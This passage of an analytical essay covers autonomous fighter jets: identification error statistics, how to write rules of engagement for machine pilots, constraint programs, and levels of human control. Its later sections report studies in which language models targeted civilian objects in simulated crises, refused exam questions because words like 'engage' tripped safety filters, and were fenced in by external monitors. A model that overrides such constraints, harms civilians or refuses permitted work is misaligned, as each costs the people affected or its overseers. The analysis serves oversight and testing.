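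A change of viewpoint can have a similar effect, as an Air Force experiment showed. Engineers trained a program to find a missile seen at an angle, then gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, though its confidence was 90 per cent. The high confidence makes the failure worse, because a decision can be referred to a person when the program's confidence is low.

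Simple disguises can defeat image-recognition software. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said in 2024 that this makes it hard for many image-recognition models to identify an aircraft. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a robot whose software had been trained to detect people walking. The software detected none of them, including two who somersaulted for 300 metres, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed up as a fir tree.

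Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so new systems probably perform better than the percentages suggest. But an enemy will keep looking for conditions that the training data left out. Decoys also fool people. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A fair comparison would therefore test pilots and software on the same decoys, though they would probably fall for different ones.

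### Why an accurate system can still raise many false alarms

Suppose a patrol meets 1,000 unidentified contacts, 20 of them hostile. Its identification software catches 95 per cent of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The software will therefore correctly flag 19 hostile contacts and wrongly flag about 10 of the 980 harmless ones. About a third of its "hostile" labels will be wrong, even though it is right about nearly 99 per cent of all contacts.

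The result depends on how common enemies are. The table uses the same software in three different skies.

| Hostile contacts per 1,000 | Correct "hostile" labels | False alarms | Share of "hostile" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 | 19 | about 10 | 34% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 10 | 84% |

Software that performs well in the first week of a war, when many contacts are enemy aircraft, could be dangerous during a ceasefire a month later, when most are airliners, even though the manufacturer's accuracy figure would be the same. A standard therefore needs to state the expected mix of contacts, and commanders need to reconsider the software's permission to fire when that mix changes.

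The same arithmetic applies to people. Air forces usually respond by adding a second check. Suppose a controller reviews the 29 flagged contacts, rejects nine out of ten false alarms, and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the real enemies. That leaves about 18 correct labels and one false one, so only about 5 per cent are wrong. But two of the 20 hostile aircraft are now missed instead of one, and either could shoot down a friendly crew.

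The improvement also assumes that the controller judges the target independently. The wingman in 1994 was a second check too, but he looked at the same helicopters from further away, and his leader misunderstood his answer. A controller who sees only the software's label and a blurred picture will tend to agree with the label.

### How many trials a test needs

The rule of thumb for crashes also applies to identification errors. If software makes no errors in 3,000 independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 1 in 1,000. A program with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 0.999 chance of getting each trial right, so its chance of getting all 3,000 right is 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent. A program with a higher error rate would have an even smaller chance.

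A single error raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. The trials must also be independent, which is hard to achieve. A drone's camera might record 30 images a second, or 3,000 images in 100 seconds. If they all show the same lorry on the same road, they are much closer to one trial than to 3,000.

The result covers only conditions like those in the test. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 trials took place in snow and the software made no mistakes in them. Those 30 trials would support only the claim that its error rate in snow is below about 10 per cent. An air force that plans to fight in winter would have learned little about how the software performs in snow. The same applies to decoys, damaged vehicles and types of aircraft that the testers left out. A standard should require a set number of trials in each important condition, and forbid the software from firing on its own identification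 in untested conditions.

Testers can measure the human standard in much the same way. They could give 100 pilots 30 recorded contacts each, with the sensor data and orders a pilot would have had, and then run the software on the same 3,000 recordings. Some recordings should recreate the events of 1994, with a friendly helicopter missing from the schedule and a transponder that does not respond. The result would be imperfect, because pilots in a simulator know that nobody will die and may expect a trick, but it would still be a much better measure than a percentage of battle deaths.

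### Two hundred pilots and two hundred copies

Two groups with the same average error rate can carry very different risks. Suppose 200 pilots each meet a similar ambiguous contact, with a 1 per cent chance of misidentifying it. If their errors are independent, about two will make a mistake. The chance that ten or more will is below 1 in 20,000.

If 200 pilots each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misidentifying a target, they will make two errors on average. Suppose instead that 200 copies of one program replace them, and that 1 per cent of situations contain something that fools it, such as a new paint scheme. If all the copies meet the same situation, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them errs and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. The average is still two errors, but an air force that can survive two mistaken shots may not survive 200, some of them at an ally's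 aircraft.

Real cases lie between these extremes. Copies of a program get sensor data from different angles and distances, so some may identify a contact correctly when others don't. Pilots share training and briefings, so they can make the same mistake, as both F-15 pilots did on the same morning. But a pilot who doubts an identification can radio the others before they fire, while low confidence in one copy's identification stops the other copies only if engineers have built in a way for it to do so.

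A standard for a fleet should therefore limit both the average error rate and the number of aircraft that may fire on the same program's identification before a person has checked the first results. A second recognition program from another supplier would help if its engineers used different training data. Two programs trained on the same pictures might make the same errors.

### How good a machine pilot should have to be

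The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for parity in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and later articles. He begins with how badly people sometimes behave. In a US Army survey from 2006, fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines questioned in Iraq agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. People under stress also interpret what they see to fit what they expect. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook a climbing Iranian airliner for a fighter diving at them in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people.

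Arkin argues that a robot can wait for better evidence before it fires because it does not need to protect itself. It also feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. He therefore thinks machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. They would have to do at least as well as people in the same situation, but would not have to be perfect. In 2013 he supported a moratorium on such weapons until they met that standard.

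The computer scientist Noel Sharkey replied in a 2012 article that this rests on technology that does not exist. He argued that sensors may detect a person or a vehicle, but no program has an adequate definition of a civilian, or the understanding of a situation that a soldier uses to recognise one. His objection is still strong for a man with a rifle in a village, but weaker for a fighter jet at 10,000 metres, which can largely be identified as military from its type, speed and radar emissions.

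Arkin mostly compares a machine with an unaided soldier, but an air force could give a human pilot the same sensors and software. If the pilot and the software make fewer mistakes together than either does alone, the software's advantage over an unaided pilot is a poor reason to remove her. Testers should measure the pilot alone, the software alone, and the two together. The combination will not always perform best, since a person who has half a second to respond may only add delay.

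It also takes many trials to show that software is as accurate as human pilots. Suppose pilots wrongly identify 2 in every 1,000 harmless contacts, and the software makes three errors in 3,000 trials. The software's observed error rate is half the pilots', but at 95 per cent confidence its true rate could be as high as 2.6 in 1,000, which is worse than theirs. With ten errors in 10,000 trials, the highest likely rate would be about 1.7 in 1,000, and testers could say with some confidence that the software makes fewer errors than the pilots.

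It is reasonable to require the software to make fewer errors than people, because its copies share the same faults and an enemy can keep searching for weaknesses after testing ends. But a very high standard can also harm people by delaying the software's approval. If the software really makes one error per 1,000 contacts where people make two, then every 100,000 contacts that people handle during the delay bring 100 avoidable mistakes. A sensible compromise is to require that even a pessimistic estimate of the software's error rate be lower than the measured human rate in each condition. The air force could then approve the software for identifying high-altitude fighters long before approving it for identifying vehicles in a town.

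Some critics would oppose autonomous weapons whatever the test results. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that killing people by machine may fail to show them the respect owed even to enemies, however accurate the machine is. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly for legal and practical reasons and partly because of this ethical objection to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines.

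Defenders answer that a person killed by an artillery shell gets no individual consideration either, and that the victim of a mistaken strike would surely have preferred the more accurate weapon. This reply is strong where the machine does spare civilians, but it does not fully answer Sparrow, whose objection also covers soldiers whom the machine identifies correctly and may lawfully kill. A government that shares his view could ban autonomous attacks on people and still use accuracy tests for attacks on drones, radars and missiles. It would then have to decide whether the ban covers attacks on crewed fighters, since the target is a machine with a person inside.

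## Writing rules of engagement for a machine pilot

Pilots will receive their government's decision about crewed fighters as a rule of engagement (ROE). ROE determine what a pilot may do about an aircraft once identification has established what it probably is. The staff who write ROE expect readers to notice gaps and either ask about them or fill them sensibly. A program does only what its engineers have provided for, so someone has to find the gaps before the flight.

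### How rules for aircrew are built

Most ROE are secret, but two public texts show how they work. The Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy of the US standing rules after a freedom-of-information request. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains sample rules that any country can adapt.

A pilot may fire at a target because of the force it belongs to or because of what it is doing. Once the proper US authority has declared a force hostile, crews may attack it without waiting for it to threaten anyone. They may fire on anyone else only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack on the United States, its forces, or people and property that they have orders to protect, or force that directly obstructs their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and in the US text, imminent "does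 not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". The people at the scene use all the facts they know at the time to judge whether force is imminent.

Other rules narrow the permission to fire:

- Positive identification rules set the evidence a pilot needs. Cole and colleagues list 13 means, including eyesight, a transponder query, thermal imaging and a comparison with known flight paths. The drafter specifies which of them a pilot must use, and how many.
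- Weapons control status is a general setting for air defence. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- No-strike lists name places that nobody may attack, such as hospitals. Restricted lists name places that crews may attack only under extra conditions.
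- Limits on collateral damage can be stricter than the law. A commander may forbid any attack that is likely to hurt a civilian, or order crews to disable a target without destroying it.

Some of these decisions belong to senior officials. An American unit commander may defend the unit without permission, but only the president or the defence secretary may authorise the defence of another country's forces. The US rules also contain numbered optional measures. Measures 001 to 099 need the defence secretary's approval, while most of the higher-numbered ones are available to lower-level commanders unless a superior withholds them. Any commander may tighten the rules. Under the Sanremo scheme, a senior authority can "retain" a rule, which then appears in the orders but has no effect until that authority activates it.

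When no rule covers an action, American commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic, but commanders under the Sanremo scheme must assume they have no authority beyond self-defence. A human pilot who joins a coalition learns about this difference in a briefing. A program written for the American default would treat any lawful action that an ally's rules don't mention as permitted, so an assessor should test what it does when no rule applies.

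### Which rules software can check

Suppose an order permits attacks on enemy drones inside a marked box, between 06:00 and 18:00, below 3,000 metres, with no more than two missiles. Staff set all these limits before take-off, and the jet's instruments supply most of the data the software must compare with them. Software is well suited to this kind of rule, and it will not lose track of the time as a tired pilot might.

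| Rule | Can software check it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Area, altitude and time | Yes | It compares fixed numbers with the jet's position and clock, though false GPS signals can mislead it |
| Number of shots | Yes | The jet can count its own launches |
| No-strike list | Yes, for listed places | The list may omit a hospital that opened last week |
| Target class | Yes, with a measured error rate | Testers can compare its labels with known objects |
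| Transponder reply | Partly | It can record that no reply came, but not why |
| Limit on civilian casualties | Partly | Comparing an estimate with a limit is easy, but the estimate may leave out people indoors |
| Hostile intent | Not reliably | An attack, a navigation error and a show of bravado can look the same |
| Surrender or distress | Not reliably | People improvise signals, and some cannot signal at all |
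| Proportionality | No | Military advantage and civilian lives have no common unit |
| Changed military purpose | No, unless someone reports the change | The reason for attacking may have gone although the target looks the same |

Hostile intent is the hardest of these for air combat. Cole and colleagues require both the capability and the intention to attack. Their examples of warning signs include aiming a weapon, flying an attack profile, closing to firing range and illuminating a ship with radar. Software can detect all of these, often sooner than a person. But Cole and colleagues warn that no checklist is conclusive, and the American text makes the same point. Rival air forces sometimes lock their radars onto each other's jets with no plan to fire, and a pilot who has flown in the area for a month knows which squadrons do it.

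Surrender is difficult for a machine pilot to recognize because aircraft have no universal signal for it. A crew might lower the landing gear, rock the wings or call on the emergency frequency. The law also protects people who parachute from an aircraft in distress, but not paratroopers on their way into battle. The two groups differ mainly in what happened to their aircraft before they jumped, and counting parachutes on camera doesn't reveal that.

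Commanders can avoid some of these judgements by setting a stricter rule that software can check. Instead of forbidding "excessive civilian harm", they could allow a machine pilot to fire only when no road, building or civilian aircraft lies within 2 kilometres of the target. The stricter rule will also prevent many lawful attacks, including some that would have saved soldiers' lives.

The UN expert group's draft of December 2025 (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025) similarly listed limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. Engineers can test whether a weapon stays within all of these limits, but whoever sets them still has to make the judgements that the software cannot.

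### Self-defence when nobody is aboard

A pilot who believes that another aircraft is about to shoot at her may fire first. The rules let her act on hostile intent in large part because she could die if she waited, and that reason does not apply to a jet with no one aboard.

The Sanremo scheme has one group of rules for defending people and a separate series for defending property. An uncrewed jet is property, so the drafter may forbid force to protect it, allow only non-deadly force, or allow deadly force. The American definition of a hostile act is wider. It includes attacks on US forces and designated property, and force that obstructs a mission, so firing a missile at an uncrewed jet would probably qualify.

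It also matters who holds the right of self-defence. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense*, Corn treats military force as an exercise of public authority, with service members acting for the state. On that view, a state could defend its jet whether or not anyone was aboard, but it would still have to decide whether protecting the jet justified killing people.

Self-defence is a narrower question in a war. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) argues that the American rules have led many people to mistake self-defence for the legal basis of force in armed conflict. An enemy fighter is a lawful target even when it threatens nobody, so a machine pilot with permission to attack it does not need a right of self-defence. That right matters most on patrols during a crisis, and when the other aircraft belongs to a country outside the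 war.

**Holding fire until attacked.** Suppose that in one year, 100 aircraft approach uncrewed jets in a way that looks like the start of an attack, and ten are attacking. If the jets wait for an actual attack, the air force loses ten jets at most. If they fire at the first signs, they may save most of the ten, but they will fire at 90 aircraft that were not attacking, many with people aboard. While it waits, a jet can turn away, release decoys or jam the other aircraft's radar, none of which kills anyone. Lin-Greenberg's wargames also suggest that losing a drone is less likely to lead to retaliation than losing a crew.

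An opponent who learns about such a rule can always choose the best moment to shoot. An air force can probably accept this risk on a peacetime patrol. The risk is much greater at the start of a war, when losing the uncrewed jets would expose the crewed fighters they were meant to protect. A commander could reduce it by lifting the restriction as soon as the government declares the other force hostile.

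**Protecting a crewed wingman.** A life is again at stake, and the American rules favour action. Self-defence includes defending other US forces nearby, and unit commanders have an obligation as well as a right to exercise it. Time is also short. A missile fired from 30 kilometres away, averaging 1,000 metres per second, arrives in about 30 seconds, which the pilot under attack will spend trying to evade it.

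Shooting down the incoming missile is the easiest response to authorise, because there is nobody in it. Firing at the aircraft that launched it is riskier. Sensors can observe a launch, so a hostile act is much easier to establish than hostile intent, but the software must still identify which aircraft fired when several are flying close together. Firing at an aircraft that only seems about to launch raises the problem of the 90 harmless approaches again. A sensible rule would authorise shooting down missiles in advance, and permit firing at the launching aircraft only when the sensors clearly link the missile to one aircraft. It would leave judgements about hostile intent to the pilot in the crewed jet.

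The software also needs a list of whom it may protect. Under the American rules, an uncrewed jet may defend a nearby American pilot, but it needs authority from the president or the defence secretary to defend a Polish one. Without that authority, an ally might die because the jet was not allowed to intervene, so planners should settle this before the two air forces fly together.

Just before the UN expert group adopted its text on autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026, Turkey stated for the record how it interprets paragraph 36D. According to a UN transcript, the Turkish delegate said the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Paragraph 36 concerns the human role, and Human Rights Watch (2026) had named it among the key elements to keep.

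The chair agreed to record the statement, but that does not make it the group's view. The statement also leaves open what self-protection includes. It could cover a jet that releases flares without asking a human, which few governments would object to, but also a jet that kills the crew of another aircraft for coming too close, under parameters that a human had approved. A government that relies on Turkey's reading should therefore specify which responses it has authorised, and against what.

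### An unidentified aircraft descends towards a ship

Suppose two countries are close to war, and neither has declared the other's forces hostile. One has closed a zone around its frigate and published a warning to pilots. An aircraft enters the zone 60 kilometres from the ship, flying at 200 metres per second. It is descending and does not answer a transponder query. A fighter is 40 kilometres from the aircraft. The orders permit force against aircraft that enter the zone and do not leave when warned. They require identification by sight and by one other means, and forbid shots from beyond visual range except in defence of the ship.

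An aircraft that stops sending a transponder signal and dives might be an attacker or an airliner in trouble. An electrical fire can disable a transponder, and if the cabin loses pressure, the crew will dive to about 3,000 metres, where the passengers can breathe.

If the aircraft is a bomber with 30-kilometre-range missiles, it will be in range of the frigate in 150 seconds. A fighter approaching head-on at 300 metres per second needs 80 seconds to reach the aircraft and perhaps 40 more to turn and come alongside. That leaves 30 seconds to look, decide and act.

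| Rule | Human pilot | Machine-piloted fighter | Missile already in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed zone | Sees on her display that the aircraft is inside | Compares coordinates | Cannot judge whether entry justified the launch |
| Identification | Queries the transponder, asks about flight plans, goes alongside | Can do the same and send pictures to a controller | Follows a radar echo or heat source |
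| Warning | Calls on the emergency frequency, rocks her wings, watches for a reaction | Can call and rock its wings, but may misunderstand an unusual reply | Cannot warn anyone |
| Distress, hijacking or defection | May notice smoke or a slumped crew | May need a person to look at the pictures | Cannot check |
| Hostile intent | Weighs the descent, the silence and what she can see | Reports the signs and holds fire | Relies on a judgement made before launch |
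| Protection of civil aircraft | Must hold fire if it is an airliner | Same rule | Can comply only if someone can divert it |

The American text lists several matters to consider before firing at an airborne object in self-defence, including civilian traffic, defectors who need safe passage, crews who are lost or in distress, hijacking, and whether the object has a crew. The intercepting pilot must also try not to startle the people in the other aircraft. Software could display the same list, but it cannot rule out an item just because no evidence of it has appeared, since an unconscious crew, for example, will not report a problem.

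Cole and colleagues also suggest changing course to see whether the other side keeps to an attack profile. This works better against a small boat than against a jet, because a fast frigate moves less than a kilometre in one minute, and a bomber 40 kilometres away would hardly need to turn to keep heading for it.

Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, including in closed zones. If states intercept a civil aircraft, they must avoid endangering the people aboard. They adopted the article in 1984, after the destruction of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, and it took effect in 1998.

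The article preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence, and some governments think this allows them to shoot down a hijacked airliner heading for a city. Germany passed a law permitting this, but its constitutional court struck it down in 2006, partly because the law treated the passengers as objects. Because governments disagree so deeply about this exception, none should leave the decision to a program. In wartime, the law of armed conflict governs most of these decisions, but an airliner carrying passengers remains a civilian object unless someone uses it for military purposes.

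The human pilot's decision depends on what she sees when she comes alongside the aircraft. If it is an airliner, she escorts it and tells the frigate. If it is a bomber with an anti-ship missile under its wing, and it keeps coming after clear warnings, she can reasonably conclude that it shows hostile intent and fire to defend the ship. If cloud hides it, she has no good option in the 30 seconds available, and the frigate's captain may have to rely on the ship's own defences.

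The machine-piloted fighter can reach the aircraft just as fast and may get a sharper picture. It should send the picture to a controller and hold fire unless a person finds hostile intent. If engineers programmed it with only the zone rule, it would have permission to shoot down an airliner that had an electrical fire, because the airliner had entered the zone, received a warning and not left. A breach of the zone should be only one of the conditions for firing.

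A missile fired from 20 kilometres away may arrive in about 20 seconds. If the airliner's crew get a radio working and call for help eight seconds after launch, the pilot has about 12 seconds to stop a missile that may have no abort command. She could stop sending it corrections, but its own radar may still find the airliner. Every rule in the table therefore has to be satisfied before launch.

### Putting the rules into software

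The safest known method is to keep the rules out of the part of the software that learns. Engineers may train a program to fight by rewarding it for winning, and nobody can be sure what it has learned about an order that it met only a few times. A separate constraint program can check each shot against the rules:

1. Operations staff and lawyers turn each rule into a condition that software can test, and list the rules they cannot convert.
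2. Testers try the conditions on invented cases, including some in which the right answer is to hold fire.
3. The commander approves the file, which carries a serial number and an expiry time.
4. In flight, the learned program proposes a shot.
5. The constraint program tests every condition. It blocks the shot if any condition is false or unknown, and otherwise passes it on to whoever has to approve it.

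Unknowns are easy to mishandle in the last step. A programmer might write "block if the transponder reply is friendly", which allows the shot when there is no reply. The condition for firing should require positive evidence that the target is hostile.

This arrangement resembles the run-time monitor that keeps a jet from hitting the ground, but the safe action is simpler because the jet only has to hold its fire. Holding fire can still endanger others, as in the wingman's case.

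The *Operational Law Handbook* says that lawyers and operators must "speak the same language" to write effective ROE. For a machine pilot, software engineers must share that language too. A lawyer who cannot read the code should at least review its output in several hundred cases.

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who argued that machines might obey the law better than soldiers, proposed an early version of this design in the late 2000s. His "ethical governor" sat between the program that chose an attack and the weapon. It first checked whether the attack would break any prohibition. If not, it checked that the robot's orders called for the attack. It then searched for a weapon and firing position that would keep expected civilian harm within limits, and withheld permission if there was none.

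One of Arkin's simulations drew on an event in Afghanistan in 2006, when an American drone filmed a large group of suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral and US forces did not attack. In the simulation, the governor blocked the attack because the group was in a cemetery, which the rules protected. The governor applied the rule correctly, but the simulation supplied the location as a cemetery. A real drone would have had to identify the cemetery from a map or a picture, and someone would have had to assign numerical values to military necessity for the last step.

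Outside checks are still useful with newer software. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes trials in which language models gave commands to drones through a server. The server had a geofence, a boundary that it would not let a drone cross whatever the model ordered. Of 1,037 trials across all the missions, 123 failed, or 11.9 per cent. In another 49, the model itself declined the dangerous flight, so the fence was not tested. These count as passes if the only question is whether the drone stayed safe. Counting them as failures raises the failure rate to 16.6 per cent. ROE tests need the same distinction, because a broken constraint can go unnoticed if the pilot program never attempts a forbidden shot. Testers should deliberately send forbidden shots to the constraint program.

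*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a more ambitious version. A legal officer would review the ROE, the targeting directives and the commander's intent as machine-readable clauses. An interlock would apply these clauses before the system acted, with enforcement in hardware for physical systems. If the software changed after its weapons review, the next check would detect the change and withdraw or narrow its permission to operate. This is valuable because an update could otherwise make the review meaningless. The claim that the commander's judgement would then apply to every engagement is less convincing, because the clauses contain that judgement only for situations someone foresaw, which might not include an airliner on fire.

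### Language models that read the rules

Fixed conditions cannot cover rules that need judgement, so some researchers have tried language models, which can read ROE as written. The simplest test is a multiple-choice exam. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions about the law of war, ROE and military ethics. Published average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. The best models did well on weapons control status, positive identification and hostile intent. A few refused some questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters.

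These are good exam results, but the questions contain all the relevant facts and offer three answers, one of them correct, while a pilot has to notice the facts first. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which three models had to choose targets over several turns. All three, including GPT-4o, which shared the top score in the exam, targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. The two tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that knowing a rule in an exam is weak evidence that a model will follow it during an operation.

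*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with legal problems such as human shields and protected sites. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, made a legally compliant choice in 92.0 per cent of cases, and the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, in 31.0 per cent. Models that made illegal choices had mostly failed to identify that a legal limit applied. Compliance closely followed how often a model mentioned the relevant limit, which was 90.4 per cent for the best model and 25.4 per cent for the smallest.

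Model size matters because a jet or munition may have to carry its own computer. When Li and colleagues compressed the smallest model to save memory, its compliance fell to 7.5 per cent. It also took an average of 17 seconds to answer on a laptop, but the test allowed only five. In the frigate scenario, that delay would use up more than half the time left after the fighter came alongside. A weakness of the scores is that the three models that marked the answers were also among the nine tested, although they followed checklists that military lawyers had written. More capable models have appeared since the test.

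A model may do better if it can look up the rules. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) simulated a military checkpoint with drones and ground robots. For each command, the system retrieved the three most relevant rules, and a language model used them to propose an action. The same model, given different instructions, then checked the action for violations. The best of four small models had a 100 per cent success rate and took 4.17 seconds on average.

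This is an encouraging result for a simple task. But the system chose its three rules largely by how closely their words matched the command, and the frigate scenario needs at least six. A search that matches words could also easily retrieve the wrong rule on "proportionality", which in self-defence means using no more force than the threat requires and in the law of attack concerns harm to civilians. The second check may not catch the mistake, because a model that overlooks a rule once is likely to overlook it again.

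For now, language models seem more useful for drafting and checking the conditions than for deciding whether to fire. A model could read a new ROE message, propose changes to the rule file and point out contradictions hours before take-off, when a lawyer has time to correct its mistakes. In flight, it could advise a machine pilot to hold fire, but it should not be able to overrule the constraint program.

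### Obeying the rules and still failing

A machine can follow every condition in its file and still do something its commander would have forbidden. In the frigate scenario, the orders permit force against an aircraft that stays after a warning. A program may record the warning as given after transmitting it, even if the aircraft's radio is dead or, like the Black Hawks' radios in 1994, tuned to another frequency. The condition should therefore require evidence that the other crew received the warning, such as a reply or a change of course.

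A message's format can cause the same kind of mistake. The US standing rules include sample messages about an invented border conflict. In the first, American forces must stay 50 nautical miles from two coasts. A later one repeats that measure in its fourth line, which evidently lists cancelled measures, and only the closing remarks explain that it no longer applies. An officer who knows the format would understand this at once, but a program that collected every measure in the message would put the old restriction back. This error would only keep forces too far away. If the cancelled measure had been a permission to fire, the program could start attacking again after its commander had told it to stop.

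Enemies will also look for limits in the rules and exploit them. If a machine pilot never fires at anything with a civilian transponder code, a bomber can transmit one while it approaches a ship. Pretending to be a civilian aircraft in order to attack is a war crime, but that would not save the ship's crew. An enemy could also provoke a mistake, for example by sending a cheap drone on an attack profile close to an airliner's route. Because every jet carries the same rules, a trick that works on one can work on all of them. Keeping the rules secret helps for a while, and so does varying details such as how close an aircraft may come before a jet reacts. Testers should also give a team playing the enemy a copy of the rules and pay it to find ways around them.

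The rules can also expire while a jet is out of contact. Suppose a jet loses its link at 13:40 and a ceasefire begins at 14:00. Its stored rules still permit attacks on enemy aircraft, which are now flying home. A human pilot without a radio might also miss the news, but she may know from the morning briefing that talks were under way, and she may suspect a ceasefire when nobody shoots at her. American staff have to ensure that the whole force uses only the most current ROE, but they cannot do this for a jet that has lost its link.

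Expiry times offer a partial solution. Permissions to attack could lapse 15 minutes after the last confirmed contact, while prohibitions stay in force until someone cancels them. In the example, the jet's permission would end at 13:55, five minutes before the ceasefire. With a 30-minute limit it would last until 14:10, so the jet could shoot down an aircraft during the ceasefire. But the shorter the limit, the easier it is for an enemy to disarm the fleet by jamming its links. A commander must weigh these risks for each mission, and might accept a long limit against cruise missiles, which have nobody aboard, and a very short one against crewed aircraft during peace talks.

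## Deciding which decisions stay with a human

A commander who lets a permission to attack stay valid after the radio link is lost has already decided that the weapon's software may act alone for a while. Almost every government says that humans must keep control of such weapons, but "human control" can mean that a pilot approves each missile or that a planner marked the area where the weapon may attack on a map the night before.

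### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Link | Display | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each shot | No shot | Two-way, at the moment of every shot | The evidence about one target, including anything that doesn't fit | An operator free to study each proposal |
| A person approves a target group | Attacks on that group go ahead | Two-way when the person picks the group, and again if it changes | Every member of the group, with a mark on any that joined or left | An operator for each group |
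| A person watches and can veto | The attack goes ahead | Two-way and fast, all the time | An early warning of each attack and the time left to stop it | A supervisor with almost no other task |
| A person only sets limits of area, time, target type and number of attacks | Attacks inside the limits go ahead | None after launch | Before launch, a picture of everything that could enter the area | Planners, intelligence analysts and a lawyer, all before launch |

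The second column matters most to the people who might be hit. If an operator looks away for ten seconds, the air force may lose a chance to fire when each shot needs the operator's approval, but the weapon could shoot down an airliner when the operator only has a veto.

One aircraft can use several of these arrangements on the same flight. A jet might release flares within preset limits, shoot down incoming missiles unless someone stops it, and need approval for every shot at a crewed aircraft. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue against a single level of control for all autonomous weapons, because milder control may be enough for some systems that defend against rockets and missiles. They equally criticize a Dutch approach that would leave a weapon unrestrained after activation, especially among civilians. It makes sense for a standard to assign an arrangement to each kind of target and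 place.

### Who fires the uncrewed jets' missiles

The US Air Force says its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) use the strictest arrangement. When it announced the YFQ-44A's missile shot in July 2026, it stated that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon stays "exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control "at all times". In the same announcement, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most important weapons programs, said the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

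The two statements fit together if the "sequence" means the steps before and after a human decision. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) describes the test that way. The jet's software searched for the simulated target, locked on and computed an intercept course. A human supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer then carried out the release.

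White's words would also cover an arrangement in which a pilot set the parameters as "enemy fighters in this box for the next ten minutes" and the jet could fire whenever a contact matched them. The Air Force might still say a human had decided to release the weapon, but the human would have approved a description without seeing the aircraft. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the jet would then be an autonomous weapon system rather than the semi-autonomous one the Air Force describes.

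An assessor can use the jet's log to tell the two apart. Each approval should come after the software has found the target, and should specify one radar track and how many missiles may be fired at it. The approval should lapse if the software loses the track or reclassifies it. The phrase "at all times" is harder to defend, since no radio link works all the time.

General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired its missile in November at the China Lake range, and Stassis reported it on 1 December. Testers had first checked its data link and whether it executed operator commands precisely, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. The two jets' shots are good evidence that an order to fire reaches the missile, but a real test of the operator would include some bad proposals among the good ones. An operator could also be much busier in the Emerald Flag exercise, which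 both jets are due to join in December.

### How many seconds the operator has

Two jets that fly towards each other at 270 metres per second each close at 540 metres per second. They cover 40 kilometres in 74 seconds. How much of that time an operator has for thinking depends on assumptions, which here are as follows:

- The uncrewed jet detects the other aircraft at 40 kilometres, and neither turns.
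- Messages go by satellite and take two seconds each way, so the link uses up four seconds.
- The software takes 20 seconds to query the transponder, compare the radar return with stored signatures and propose a shot.
- The operator takes 15 seconds to read the proposal, and has nothing else to do.

That leaves 74 − 4 − 20 − 15 = 35 seconds in which to decide or to ask a controller about airliners.

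If the same operator has four jets and each meets a contact at the same moment, the four computers can identify their contacts in parallel, so the operator still has 50 seconds after the delays. Split equally, that is 12.5 seconds per contact, less than it takes to read one proposal. The operator could instead study two contacts properly, with ten seconds to decide on each, but would have no time left for the other two.

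Even these figures overstate the time the operator has to decide, because they include all the time until the two aircraft meet. If the other aircraft can fire from 20 kilometres away, the operator has to decide before it gets that close.

| Detected at | Deadline | Total time | Time to decide, one jet | Time to decide on each contact, four jets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km | When the aircraft meet | 74 s | 35 s | None |
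| 40 km | At 20 km | 37 s | None | None |
| 80 km | At 20 km | 111 s | 72 s | 7 s |

Detecting the aircraft earlier helps far more than a faster link. A link with no delay would save four seconds, while detecting the aircraft at 80 kilometres adds 74 seconds. Identification can also start earlier if another aircraft or a ground radar has already been tracking it.

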